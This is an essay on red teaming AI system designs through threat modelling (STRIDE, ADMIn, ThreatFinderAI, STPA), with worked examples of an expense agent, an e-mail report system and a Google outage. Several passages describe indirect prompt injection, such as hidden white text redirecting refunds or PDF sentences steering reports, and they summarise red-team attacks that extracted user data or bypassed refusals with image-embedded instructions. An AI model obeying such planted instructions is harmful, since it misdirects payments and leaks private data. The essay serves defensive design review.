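# Red Teaming an AI System's Architecture at the Design Stage

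## What it means to red team a design

Red teaming means assigning a group of people to find out how a plan or system could fail. Armies did it first, and computer security specialists took it up in the 1980s. AI companies adopted the term around 2023, mostly for attacks on existing language models. Design-stage red teaming happens before anyone has built the system, so the team works from documents. The team examines the architecture, which is the plan of the system's components, what each one does, and how data and commands pass between them. A component is any separable part, such as a model, a database, a filter, a library of outside code or a person who approves something.

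### An expense assistant on paper

A hypothetical company wants an assistant to handle travel expenses. An employee uploads a hotel bill as a PDF and asks for reimbursement. A free third-party library extracts the text from the PDF, and a document store keeps that text next to the company's expense policy. A language model reads the request, looks up the bill and the policy, and decides whether the claim is valid. If it is, the model calls its one tool, a payment function that sends money to a bank account. A language model connected to tools in this way is an agent, meaning it can act as well as write.

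A reviewer would probably start by drawing all this as a data flow diagram, which shows a system as outside parties (the employee, the hotel, the bank), processes (the library, the model, the payment tool), data stores, and the flows of data between them. The reviewer would then add the trust boundaries, the lines where data or commands pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling* puts the boundary at the edge of what the system's owner directly controls, usually as a dotted line. According to Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling*, the system may have to treat data that crosses the boundary as untrusted, and check it or block it.

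The expense assistant has one boundary where the bill comes in, because an employee uploads the bill but a hotel wrote it. Another boundary surrounds the library. A less obvious one lies between the model and the payment tool, because the model is inside the company but its output depends on its input, part of which came from the hotel.

Once the drawing is done, the reviewer can ask how the components might interact in unexpected ways. Suppose the bank is slow. The payment tool sends £180, waits ten seconds for a confirmation and reports a timeout. The model has instructions to complete the claim, so it calls the tool two more times. All three payments go through, and the employee receives £540. Every component met its specification, but the plan lacks a rule governing how they work together, such as a requirement that the tool pay each claim number only once.

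A red team also asks what happens outside the conditions the designers had in mind. Here, they assumed a PDF with text in it and amounts in pounds. If someone uploads a phone photograph of a crumpled bill, the library finds no text and returns an empty result, which the plan doesn't cover. The model might reject the claim or take the amount from the employee's own message. A Japanese bill for 18,000 yen, less than £100, might go through as £18,000.

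A red team asks how someone could corrupt or intercept the data on its way. A dishonest hotel could add a line of white text on a white background, telling the model that refunds now go to a different account. The employee cannot see the line, but the library extracts it with everything else. If the model follows the instruction, the hotel has carried out an indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft's AI red team, gives a similar example in which a scammer's e-mail makes an e-mail assistant show its user a malicious link.

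The Microsoft team advises assuming that a model given untrusted input can produce any output, and that a model given private information may reveal it. A design reviewer then doesn't have to predict which wording would fool the model, and can ask what the payment tool would do with the worst command it could receive. In this plan, it would pay any sum to any account. Taking the account number from the payroll records and setting a spending limit would remove most of that danger, and at this stage the change requires editing only a few lines of a document. Because the model can search everybody's bills, it could also reveal private information to an employee who asks, such as where a colleague spent the weekend.

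The reviewer also has to ask what risks come with the chosen algorithms, frameworks and third-party parts. The expense assistant's PDF library, for example, opens files from strangers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found a flaw of this kind in a real AI video-processing service, which relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling media files. An attacker could upload a specially made video and potentially reach the service's internal resources. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment without network access. A reviewer of the expense assistant could ask for the same isolation before anyone installs the PDF library. The reviewer can also reasonably ask why the plan uses a language model to check a bill against a spending limit, since this is arithmetic, which ordinary code does the same way every time.

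The reviewer did all of this without a running system but does not know how often the model would obey the white text, or whether the bank ever takes longer than ten seconds.

### Seven stages, one of them design

The questions in this example come from *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, a position paper by Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025). The paper argues that AI red teaming has narrowed to finding flaws in individual models, although red teaming began as a way to challenge a project before it was approved. It proposes micro-level red teaming, which probes the model, and macro-level red teaming, which covers the whole system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

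At inception, the team asks whether the problem needs AI at all and has the owners write down what the system must never do. (Had the company written "never pay an account that does not belong to the claimant", the hotel's hidden text would have mattered much less.) At the data stage, the team reviews how the owners collect, store and protect their data, including whether an attacker could plant malicious samples in it. During development, it examines the training, the tools and the outside code. At deployment, it considers what happens if updates fail or outside services stop responding. During maintenance, it looks for slow declines in performance and for alarms so frequent that staff ignore them. The team also reviews the system's retirement, since old data stays in backups and other systems may still depend on the retired one.

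At the design stage, Majumdar and colleagues want the team to look for weaknesses that arise from interfaces, architectural choices and connections to existing systems. The four questions for this stage cover unexpected interactions, conditions outside the intended ones, corrupted or intercepted data flows, and the consequences of choosing particular algorithms, frameworks and third-party components. They also ask whether users might game the system or rely on it too much, and how it communicates uncertainty and handles errors. They want monitoring and control in the architecture from the beginning, and they want the team to question whether the planned oversight is practical and would survive failures elsewhere. If the expense assistant relies on a manager to approve every payment as a safeguard, a reviewer would want to know what the manager sees on the screen, how many claims arrive in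 a day, and who approves them when the manager is away.

This passage lists questions, but Majumdar and colleagues do not say what to draw, in what order to ask the questions, how to rank the answers or when to stop. Two competent reviewers could therefore ask the same questions about the same plan and produce quite different lists of faults. The passage also offers no experiment showing that teams with these questions find more faults than teams without them.

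So reviewers borrow procedures from security and safety engineering. Security engineers use threat modelling, a structured review that starts from a model of a system's architecture and lists what could go wrong with its security. Its tools include STRIDE, a checklist of six types of threat, and attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into steps and alternatives. Safety engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for hazards in the commands and feedback that pass between components. It is unclear whether these methods fit AI systems. Majumdar and colleagues themselves warn that cybersecurity practice may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically and depend so much on the people around them, and they leave tools for mapping interactions between components to future work.

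Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) also argue for looking at whole systems in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. They point out that components which are safe and secure individually can interact in ways that make a system vulnerable, and that with proper controls, engineers can build a secure system out of insecure components. The second point may be the more useful one for AI, because many known weaknesses of models have no patch. For example, researchers have studied images altered to fool classifiers for over a decade, with little progress on making the classifiers robust. If the model will stay weak, the protection has to come from the parts around it, and the architecture determines what those parts can do. Sinha and colleagues therefore want teams to test secure-by-design assumptions earlier in development.

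### Red teams that attacked plans

The "red" in "red team" comes from *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in the early nineteenth century, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team represented the Soviet Union. Exercises like these test a plan while it is still easy to change.

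The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by an advisory committee to the US Secretary of Defense, defined red teams as teams that an organisation sets up to challenge its own plans, programmes and assumptions. It included devil's advocates and independent advisers as well as surrogate adversaries, who play the enemy. One success it described was a Navy programme that had looked since the early 1970s for ways an enemy could threaten American missile submarines. That team had access to the details of what it was criticising and answered to a senior official outside the submarine programme's management.

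The chairman of the Defense Science Board called the Pentagon's wider record with red teams "mixed at best". Timing was one reason. The board found that managers too often called in a red team after major problems had appeared or after they had spent too much money. It also warned that a red team that comes in very early and is too heavy-handed can get a promising idea written off as a failure. Design-stage reviewers run that risk more than most because the plan has no results yet to support it.

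In computer security, the US National Security Agency set up red teams in the 1980s to assess classified systems. The closest precedent for attacking designs is the Information Design Assurance Red Team (IDART) at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Michael Skroch started the team in 1996. Sandia's 2000 news release *Keep telling yourself* reports that over two years the team had broken into or devised successful mock attacks on 35 out of 35 information systems, sometimes after telling the defenders exactly how and when it would attack. The team still preferred to start while a system was being designed.

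Sandia's *IDART* sets out the method in five activities. The assessors:

1. describe the system and its architecture;
2. identify "nightmare consequences";
3. analyse the system's security strengths and weaknesses;
4. look for vulnerabilities that could lead to the nightmares;
5. document the results and recommend fixes in order of priority.

Red teamers examine the design from the viewpoint of particular adversaries, each with a certain amount of knowledge, access, money and willingness to take risks. The system's own staff share documents and join the discussions. For the expense assistant, the worst outcome might be a drained bank account, and the adversary might be a hotel clerk whose only access to the company is through the bills the hotel issues. Those bills bring the clerk surprisingly close to the payment tool.

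Sandia's *Red Teaming Quick Reference Sheet* (2017) calls this type of work design assurance red teaming. It doesn't require a working system, and it is often most useful when the team assesses prototypes or early design documents. Penetration testing, in which a team tries to defeat a system's security controls, usually does require one, and it covers only what an attacker could do at one point in time.

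The 35 successes in the Sandia record show that the defences of the time were poor, but not how many of those weaknesses a reviewer would have spotted in the design documents. Sandia also says that assessments cost less and help more during design and development. This is plausible, since a weakness is easier to remove before other things depend on it, but Sandia gives no figures and performs the assessments itself.

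The approaches also differ in scope. *Red Teaming for Program Managers* (Robbins, Clem and colleagues, 2007), a set of course slides, defines red teaming as authorised, adversary-based assessment for defensive purposes. A strictly Sandia-style team might never have looked for the case of the slow bank that paid an employee three times, because no adversary was involved. The questions from Majumdar and colleagues cover accidents as well as attacks. The slides also caution that red teaming may be a poor choice when the operating environment is unknown, which is relevant to anyone planning to red team a general-purpose agent.

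### Reviewing a plan and testing a product

Most of what AI companies call red teaming differs from red teaming a design because it attacks a system that already exists. By October 2024 Microsoft's team had carried out over 80 operations covering more than 100 products, some bare models and others complete applications. The team starts from harms that could occur in the real world, works backwards to the paths an adversary might take, and then tries those paths. In one operation the testers used prompts in a language that is scarce in training data to discover the names of internal functions. They then used an indirect prompt injection to get the system to write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data.

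This kind of testing reveals facts that no diagram contains. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to get illegal content out of a model that accepts both text and images. The model usually refused when they typed the request, but often complied when they overlaid the malicious instructions on an image. A design reviewer could have identified both types of input, but only the test showed which was weaker. Testers can also measure how often a behaviour occurs. To look for gender bias in an image generator, the team sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

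Other problems in the same report would have been visible in the design. An old media program with access to the internal network is part of the architecture, and so is a model that reads documents from strangers while holding private data. Finding such problems by testing the finished product amounts to a late design review, and someone then has to fix a system that already exists.

The testing sense of the term has become standard. In *AI Red Teaming*, written for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Spring and Bawa define it as third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems and place it within software testing. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) looked at six publicly reported exercises, including those for Bing Chat, GPT-4 and Claude 2. All six examined an existing model or product, and the survey found no agreement on what red teaming should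 cover or how a team should organise it. None of the 99 papers on AI red teaming that Sinha and colleagues discuss reported a pre-engagement stage, in which a security team settles its aims and scope before testing begins. Published work is an incomplete guide to practice, and Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that companies may use methods they do not disclose. Some may well review designs in private.

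### Is this threat modelling under another name?

A security engineer could object that "design-stage red teaming", as the expense example shows it, is a new label for something software teams have known how to do for years. *Threat modeling in practice*, a guide from the software security nonprofit OWASP, recommends starting from a framework by the security specialist Adam Shostack, which opens with the questions "What are we working on?" and "What can go wrong?" The guide suggests using architecture diagrams to help answer them. A course chapter from the University of Wisconsin tells students to identify the users, components, resources, trust boundaries and flows, then work out which vulnerabilities could affect the system. The reviewer of the expense assistant did these things, more or less in that order. On this view, the new label may even do harm if it leads AI developers to ignore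 the existing methods.

Traditional threat modelling already covers interactions between components. A data flow diagram shows what passes between them, and trust boundaries mark the crossings because problems start there. Majumdar and colleagues undersell this practice when they say that it focuses on individual components, whereas AI systems also need a review of what emerges when components, people and other agents interact. Their claim is therefore not a very good explanation of what it means to red team a design.

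Gerber, who served on the red team of US Central Command in 2012 and 2013, distinguishes red teaming from wargaming in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (2026). A wargame tests a plan against an enemy's moves to find flaws in its execution, while a red team challenges the plan's assumptions to find flaws in its conception. In 2013 the command assumed in its plans that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The red team disputed both assumptions. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021 and Assad stayed in power until the end of 2024, so planning troop movements more carefully would not have fixed the plans.

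Gerber is writing about war plans and contrasts red teaming with wargames, so applying her contrast to threat modelling is an analogy. The techniques of red teaming and threat modelling overlap almost completely, and a good threat modeller who seriously asks "What are we working on?" will also find some bad assumptions. But a red team has permission to question more. Someone hired to model threats to the expense assistant would find the hidden text, the risky library and the shared store of bills, and would suggest a safeguard for each. A red team could also ask why the model needs the payment tool at all, when it could fill in a form for a payroll clerk, and whether the company has any reason to believe that employees will report an overpayment.

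Raising doubts about a plan is easier than acting on them. In 2013, Central Command's planners acknowledged the red team's scenarios but struggled to use them because they had no process for turning a doubt into a contingency plan. Gerber wants red teams to present their findings directly to commanders, and planners to explain in writing why they set a finding aside. A software company could do the same in its design reviews.

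## Three review methods applied to one customer e-mail system

Security engineers developed threat modelling for ordinary software, and few people have checked how well it works on a real AI system. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three threat-modelling methods meant for AI to the same system, a small firm's software that reads customers' e-mails and uses language models to write market reports for the customers.

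The firm's data flow diagram contains ten processes, seven data stores, 27 data flows and two outside parties. The software processes e-mails, generates reports, registers customers and displays dashboards. Most of its components come from Microsoft. Power Platform moves work between steps and manages the customer data, Azure OpenAI supplies the language models, and Power BI produces the dashboards. The firm does not train its own models.

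The researchers concentrated on four processes that use language models: one processes attached PDFs, one processes validated e-mails, one prepares customer records, and one writes the reports. (Elsewhere they count only three language-model components and don't explain the difference.) They also examined the flows into and out of these processes, at most 11 in total. They left out six processes, all seven data stores and at least 16 flows.

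The software seems to exist already, so this was not strictly a design-stage review. But the methods need only a diagram, so a team could have applied them before writing any code.

### Following one PDF with STRIDE

Much of the work on threat modelling for AI starts from STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of six threats. Shostack (2007), in *STRIDE chart*, pairs each threat with the security property it violates:

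| Threat | What happens | Property it violates |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone impersonates a person or thing | Authentication |
| Tampering | Someone modifies data or code | Integrity |
| Repudiation | Someone denies having done something | Non-repudiation |
| Information disclosure | Someone sees what they have no right to see | Confidentiality |
| Denial of service | Users lose the service or get a worse one | Availability |
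| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains abilities without authorisation | Authorisation |

Microsoft used to ask its developers to look at a diagram and brainstorm. Shostack reports that this worked much better with some structure.

STRIDE matches types of threat to the parts of the diagram. In the version that Hernan, Lambert and colleagues (2006) describe in *Uncover Security Design Flaws Using the STRIDE Approach*, the reviewer checks outside parties for spoofing and repudiation, data flows and data stores for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and processes for all six types of threat. The firm's full diagram produces 166 questions, 81 of them about data flows. The reviewer plans a defence against each threat that seems real, then repeats the process until the remaining risk is acceptable.

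Reviewers should check the drawing first. Something should write to every data store and something should read from it, and data should always pass through a process on its way from a person to a disk. If nothing reads from a store, the designer has probably left something out.

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues did not run plain STRIDE, but their description of the system is detailed enough to show how it would go. Suppose a furniture retailer e-mails a PDF of its sales figures. The PDF process extracts the figures, they end up in the retailer's records, and the report process later uses those records. (The paper names the e-mailed attachment and the finished report, and the route between them is a guess.)

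The retailer is an outside party. A competitor could forge the retailer's address to request a report, which is spoofing. The retailer could also deny ordering a report to avoid paying for it, so the firm should keep the original e-mail.

The attachment is a data flow. Someone with access to the mailbox could read or alter the figures, and someone without access could delay the real attachments by flooding the mailbox with others.

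The PDF process takes longest to review because all six threats apply. Another program could pose as this process and collect the attachments. A malformed file could corrupt the program's memory. If nobody keeps a log, the firm can't show later which PDF a number came from. The model might mix in another customer's figures, or a 3,000-page PDF might tie it up for hours at the firm's expense. The PDF could also include a sentence telling the model to describe a rival retailer as close to bankruptcy. If the model follows this instruction, the PDF's author, who only has permission to supply data, can also give commands, which is elevation of privilege.

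The extracted figures then go into a data store, where a false figure can outlast the e-mail and reappear in every later report. Reviewers ask all six questions again about the report process and three about the finished report, including whether it could reach the wrong customer.

The weakness of this procedure is that reviewers go through the diagram one element at a time. As Hernan and colleagues admit, threats often appear only when someone connects systems.

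### New meanings for old letters

The bankruptcy sentence is an indirect prompt injection, which fits quite well under elevation of privilege, one of STRIDE's original categories. Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss also classify prompt injection this way in *ADMIn*, the source of one of the three methods in the study. Other researchers think reviewers of AI systems need more help than the original categories provide.

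In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) keep STRIDE's six threat categories but give each an AI meaning. Tampering becomes the poisoning of data or models, information disclosure becomes the recovery of training data through repeated queries, and elevation of privilege becomes bypassing a model's safety training. They tried the method on a chatbot that read customers' e-mails, and it identified indirect prompt injection as a likely threat. When they tested the chatbot with 50 hostile prompts, three times each, 80% of the attacks succeeded. After they cleaned up the retrieved text and marked the e-mails as separate from the instructions, the success rate fell to 15%.

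This shows that the threat was real, but it is an easy test of the method because most people who have heard of prompt injection would expect it in a chatbot that reads strangers' e-mails. The new meanings also have a drawback, because a reviewer who used them instead of the old ones would look for stolen training data and could overlook a report sent to the wrong customer.

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original meanings and adds a seventh category for attacks on agents, including prompt injection and unsafe use of tools. This seems the safer approach, because it gives the reviewer another question and removes none. To automate the review, Bandara and colleagues also trained image-reading models on about 1,200 computer-generated diagrams, so that a user can submit a drawing and get back a list of threats.

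### What the three methods make a reviewer look at

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues found the three methods in the firm's study through a literature search in June 2025. The search returned 337 papers, of which eight passed screening. The researchers wanted methods that suited generative AI and had already been tried in a case study. Only two methods met both conditions, so they relaxed the case-study condition to include a third.

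The AIaaS method comes from *Threat Modeling of AI-as-a-Service Framework* (2024), which Ericsson researchers wrote for AI services in future 6G networks. The reviewer sorts the system into data, models, environment and processes, then consults a STRIDE-based list of threats and defences for each group. The lists include well-known attacks on machine learning, such as poisoning a model or working out whether a certain record was in its training data, but they don't include prompt injection by name.

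With ADMIn, the reviewer starts from attacks, grouped by whether they target the dataset, the model or the input. In the original version, the reviewer takes a standard diagram of AI software development, removes the steps the team skipped, adds any the diagram lacks, and goes through the result to see which attacks apply. As an optional last step, the reviewer relates the attacks to STRIDE.

Kumar and colleagues tried ADMIn with the developers of two systems, an app that identifies New Zealand plants and animals and a program that finds potholes in images of roads. Both work on images, so prompt injection did not apply to either. The pothole team agreed that someone could intercept data on its way to or from the model, a threat listed in the catalogue, but dismissed it because they trusted their cloud provider.

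ThreatFinderAI is a web tool, which von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, describe in seven steps. The user:

1. chooses what most needs protecting, such as the confidentiality of customer data;
2. draws the architecture, with 72 special symbols for things like prompts and trained models;
3. gets a list of the assets in the drawing;
4. gets the threats that public catalogues of attacks on AI associate with those assets;
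5. decides which threats are relevant;
6. looks up defences;
7. estimates what the remaining risks could cost.

The choice in the first step affects every later step. Von der Assen and colleagues tried the tool at a law firm that was considering a language model to draft objection letters. The firm chose confidentiality as its goal, and the tool narrowed ten assets to four. The users then narrowed the threats to two main ones, both leaks of sensitive data. They gave less weight to errors in the letters because a legal adviser would check each letter. That may be reasonable, but it assumes the adviser will keep reading carefully after the first few hundred.

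### Four risks out of nine

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared the results using OWASP's *2025 Top 10 Risk & Mitigations for LLMs and Gen AI Apps*, a list of security risks that practitioners compiled for applications built on language models. They gave a method credit for a risk if at least one threat it produced matched that risk.

| Risk | What it could mean at this firm | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
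|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A PDF contains instructions that the model follows | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | One customer's report contains another's figures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain | An outside library or model has a flaw or a backdoor | No | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning | Someone plants false data that changes what the model produces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
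| Improper output handling | Another program uses the model's output without checking it | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | The model can do more than its task requires | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | A user gets the model to reveal its developers' instructions | No | No | No |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Did not apply | – | – | – |
| Misinformation | A report contains a convincing false statement | No | No | No |
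| Unbounded consumption | Huge files use up computing time and money | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AIaaS covered three of the nine risks that applied, and the other two methods covered four each. All three methods missed the same five.

The difference between three and four depends on a judgement call, and another marker could easily have given AIaaS a four. The AIaaS lists include evasion attacks, in which someone manipulates an input to change the model's behaviour or get round the intended processing. That is close to prompt injection, but the researchers gave no credit for it. They say they left out matches that were not clear enough. They did give credit for data poisoning, which AIaaS doesn't name either, by accepting STRIDE's tampering category as a way to reach it.

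The choice of reference list matters even more. Von der Assen and colleagues had earlier asked four experts to list the threats to a healthcare platform, then had seven people without cybersecurity knowledge do the same using ThreatFinderAI. According to the experts, four of the seven found every relevant threat. The tool looks excellent against the experts' list and mediocre against the other, partly because the experts might have missed the same threats as the participants.

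*Securing AI Systems* (2025) points out that OWASP's list doesn't categorise attackers' techniques in detail and that its focus on language models may make it less useful for other AI systems. The list's headings are also broad, so one vague threat counts as much as ten precise ones.

Still, the five missing risks are not obscure. OWASP (2026) checked its experts' opinions against thousands of real incidents for the 2026 edition of its list. The new edition has the same ten categories in a different order, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, although system prompt leakage has become the broader "hidden context exposure". All three methods missed excessive agency and supply chain risks, which SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists as third and fourth in the new ranking.

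### Why the methods missed the same risks

All three methods focus the review mainly on the model and the data around it. This works for prompt injection and poisoning, where the attack arrives through an input, but most of the risks the methods miss come from outside the model and that data.

Supply chain risk is the clearest case. The diagram shows the PDF process as a single circle, which includes the outside code that opens the PDFs. Data flows through that code when the system runs, but a developer installed the code earlier. None of the three methods has symbols for third-party AI libraries or for the packaged environments in which programs run. ThreatFinderAI looks up threats only for what the user has drawn, so it finds none for a library missing from the diagram. Attackers targeted one third-party AI library, LiteLLM, twice in 2026.

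Improper output handling happens one step after the model. Suppose the model writes a report that includes a fragment of web code copied from a PDF, and the dashboard runs the code when a customer opens the page. The fault is in the dashboard, which is ordinary software. The researchers may have missed this problem partly because they examined only the language-model processes and the flows that touch them. A reviewer who also examined the next process might have noticed it even with the same catalogue.

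Excessive agency is a problem of permissions, which the arrows on a data flow diagram don't show. The arrow from the customer records to the model looks the same whether the model can open one customer's file or everybody's, and whether it can only read files or also delete them. The usual remedy is least privilege, the rule that each component gets only the access its task requires. To apply it, the reviewer has to know what access each component has, so somebody must write the permissions next to the arrows.

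Misinformation can occur without an attacker. The model might misread a table and report that demand for garden chairs has doubled, leading the retailer to order 5,000 of them. Kumar and colleagues built ADMIn's catalogue from research on deliberate attacks, so it isn't surprising that this kind of mistake is missing. Such mistakes don't clearly fit any STRIDE category either. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* tells reviewers to include accidental misuse and users who rely too much on a model's answers.

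This explanation fits system prompt leakage less well. The system prompt, the developers' standing instructions to a model, is one of the model's inputs, and ThreatFinderAI has a symbol for prompts. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues don't say why this threat wasn't found.

Microsoft's guidance also says that AI systems are more likely to fail in the gaps between components than at their most obvious boundaries. It gives no figures, but the results at the firm are consistent with this claim. A reviewer could look for most of the missing risks by asking a few more questions about the same diagram. What outside code does each process use? What can each model read, change or send? Who acts on its output, and does anyone check it first? Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* recommends writing down the data flows, trust boundaries and tool permissions during design, which would answer some of these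 questions. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues want future methods to cover outside components and to trace where a model's mistakes could spread and who is supposed to catch them.

Microsoft warns that threat modelling works only on the system as it really operates and that design documents simplify that system, which is a problem for anyone working at the design stage.

### What the firm's developers thought

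Seven members of the firm's development team then rated each of the three methods on seven points, including how well it identified important threats and how much effort regular use would take. ThreatFinderAI got the highest average rating on every point. All three methods did worst on threats that involve people's behaviour as well as technology.

The developers rated the methods after reading a report that described each one, listed the threats it found and showed how it scored against OWASP's list. They had not used any of the methods, so their ratings of effort are guesses, and their ratings of coverage probably reflect the scores they had just seen. The people who used ThreatFinderAI in the healthcare exercise were less uniformly impressed, giving it usability scores between 45 and 85 out of 100, with an average of about 62.

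The developers' comments are more informative than their ratings. The developers named prompt injection, data poisoning and the disclosure of sensitive information as the most valuable findings. One said of leaks through cloud services, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own." This suggests that even an incomplete catalogue can help a team that knows its software well but has little experience with attacks on AI. The team also wanted templates, short training sessions and a connection to the ticket system they already use.

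These findings come from one system at one firm. The researchers did not attack the software, so we don't know how many of the reported threats were false alarms. The paper calls traditional methods insufficient for generative AI, but nobody gave the same diagram to a competent reviewer using plain STRIDE, with its original six categories. That reviewer might have found the bankruptcy sentence under elevation of privilege, and would also have had a reason to ask what else the model had permission to do.

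## The Google outage caused by a quota adjuster that worked as designed

Serious accidents can also happen without an attacker. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) traces one such accident at Google in 2021 to a program that did exactly what its designers intended.

Google sets quotas that limit how much computing capacity some of its internal services can use. Unused quota is wasteful, so an automatic adjuster, which Google calls the quota rightsizer, compares each service's quota with its actual use and reduces the quota if the service consistently uses less.

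In 2021 the adjuster received a wrong usage figure for a critical service and calculated a new quota far below what the service was actually using. Falzone and Treynor Sloss give no numbers, but suppose the service had a quota of 1,000 processors and was using 900. The adjuster received a usage figure of 300 and planned a quota of 350.

The designers had foreseen that a planned quota might be wrong, so they had the system delay the reduction for several weeks to give someone time to step in. But the system never notified anyone of the pending change. When the delay ended, the reduction took effect and caused a significant outage.

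*Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, by Holthaus, describes what is evidently the same incident. It gives the delay as 30 days and adds that there were indicators of the coming change, but no engineer was monitoring them.

### Working back from the outage

Falzone and Treynor Sloss explain the incident using STPA, the safety engineering method that looks for hazards in commands and feedback. It is based on an accident model that Nancy Leveson of MIT developed in the early 2000s. Leveson treats accidents as failures of control rather than chains of broken parts. Finding and repairing whatever produced the wrong usage figure would fix the broken part, but an engineer using Leveson's model would also ask why one wrong figure could take down a critical service.

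*STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) teaches the method to software engineers in four steps. Reviewers set the scope, model the system, list unsafe control actions and work out what could cause them.

To set the scope, the reviewers first list losses, which are outcomes the owners cannot accept. Klein and colleagues list loss of revenue, brand trust, and legal compliance, as well as injury or death. A loss should not mention technical causes, so a suitable one for the quota adjuster would be "people cannot use Google's products." The reviewers then list hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. A critical service with too little capacity is a hazard even when traffic is low, because traffic could rise at any time.

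The wording of a hazard affects how early engineers can detect it. If the reviewers write "a critical service has a quota below its needs", the hazard began only when the reduction took effect, which was too late. Falzone and Treynor Sloss consider the system hazardous throughout the weeks of waiting before that. To match their view, the reviewers would have to write something like "a quota below a service's needs is in force or scheduled", which would give engineers weeks to detect the hazard.

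In the second step, the reviewers draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller, which can be a person or a program, sends commands to a controlled process and receives feedback about its state. From the feedback the controller builds a model of the process, and it uses this model to choose the next command. A simple control structure for the quota system might have three levels:

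| Controller | What it controls | Command | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Quota adjuster | Cancel a planned reduction | Notice of planned reductions |
| Quota adjuster | Quota system | Reduce a service's quota | The service's current use |
| Quota system | The service | Limit its computing capacity | Measurements of its use |

Falzone and Treynor Sloss also quote four conditions for control from W. R. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of the process and a way to observe it. The engineers had a goal, and the delay gave them time to act, but the delay didn't help because they had no way to observe the planned reduction.

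### Four ways for a command to be unsafe

The reviewers next take each command and ask in what circumstances it would lead to a hazard. STPA has four types of unsafe control action. For the command "reduce the quota", they could look like this:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a necessary command | One service keeps hundreds of idle processors while a critical service has none to spare |
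| The controller gives a wrong or inadequate command | The adjuster cuts the quota to 350 processors while the service needs 900 |
| The controller gives the command at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The service needed 300 processors when the adjuster planned the cut, but needs 900 when the cut takes effect |
| The controller stops too soon or continues too long | The adjuster lowers the quota a little every day and continues after use has started to rise |

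The wrong command occurred in the 2021 incident, and the other rows are hypothetical. The precaution of delaying a reduction makes the mistimed command possible, because a figure that was correct when it was calculated can be out of date several weeks later. A reviewer who noticed this would ask for a second check of the service's use just before the reduction takes effect.

Reviewers can also turn each unsafe action into a safety requirement. Here, the adjuster must not reduce a quota below what the service currently needs. The designers would surely have agreed with that before the outage, so the useful part of the analysis is finding how the system could violate it.

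Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, divide the possible causes into four classes, according to where in the loop things go wrong. For the adjuster, the reviewers would look at:

1. the controller: the adjuster receives the correct figure of 900, but its formula produces a quota that is too small;
2. the feedback: the service is using 900 processors, but the adjuster receives a figure of 300;
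3. the path of the command: the adjuster orders a quota of 950, but the quota system receives an older order for 350;
4. the controlled process: the quota system receives the correct order but applies it to the wrong service.

Google's engineers had paid a lot of attention to the adjuster's formula. They understood the usage figure less well, which came from several data collectors and some complicated aggregation. A reviewer who assumes that the formula is right and the figure is wrong can easily see that the adjuster will reliably shrink the quota to match it.

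The same exercise works one level up, where the engineers are the controller and the unsafe action is failing to cancel a bad reduction. They might misjudge a notice, their cancellation might not reach the adjuster, or they might never receive a notice, which is what happened. The outage required both feedback problems, because a correct figure would have led to a harmless quota, and a notice would have given the engineers weeks to cancel the reduction.

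Falzone and Treynor Sloss say the remedies involved redesigning parts of Google's infrastructure that had seemed unrelated to the adjuster, but they don't describe the changes.

### What a data flow diagram leaves out

Software engineers often use data flow diagrams to understand their systems. Falzone and Treynor Sloss find a diagram with more than 100 nodes overwhelming because it's not obvious where to start reviewing it. Holthaus adds that the arrows don't distinguish commands from feedback or show which programs control which others. In a large diagram of Google's infrastructure, the usage figure would be one arrow among many, and the notice to the engineers would be missing because nobody had designed such a notice.

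A good reviewer could still have made some progress with such a diagram, since STRIDE includes tampering with data flows and the reviewer would have asked whether someone could alter the usage figure. But if the answer was that only trusted internal programs could write it, the reviewer would probably have moved on. The rule that something should read from every data store might not have helped either, since some program had to read the pending reductions to apply them.

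Every controller in a control structure needs feedback, so a missing feedback arrow is easier to notice. Holthaus shows a control structure from a real Google analysis that has only four boxes. The reviewers saw immediately that one controller was getting too little information for the decisions it had to make.

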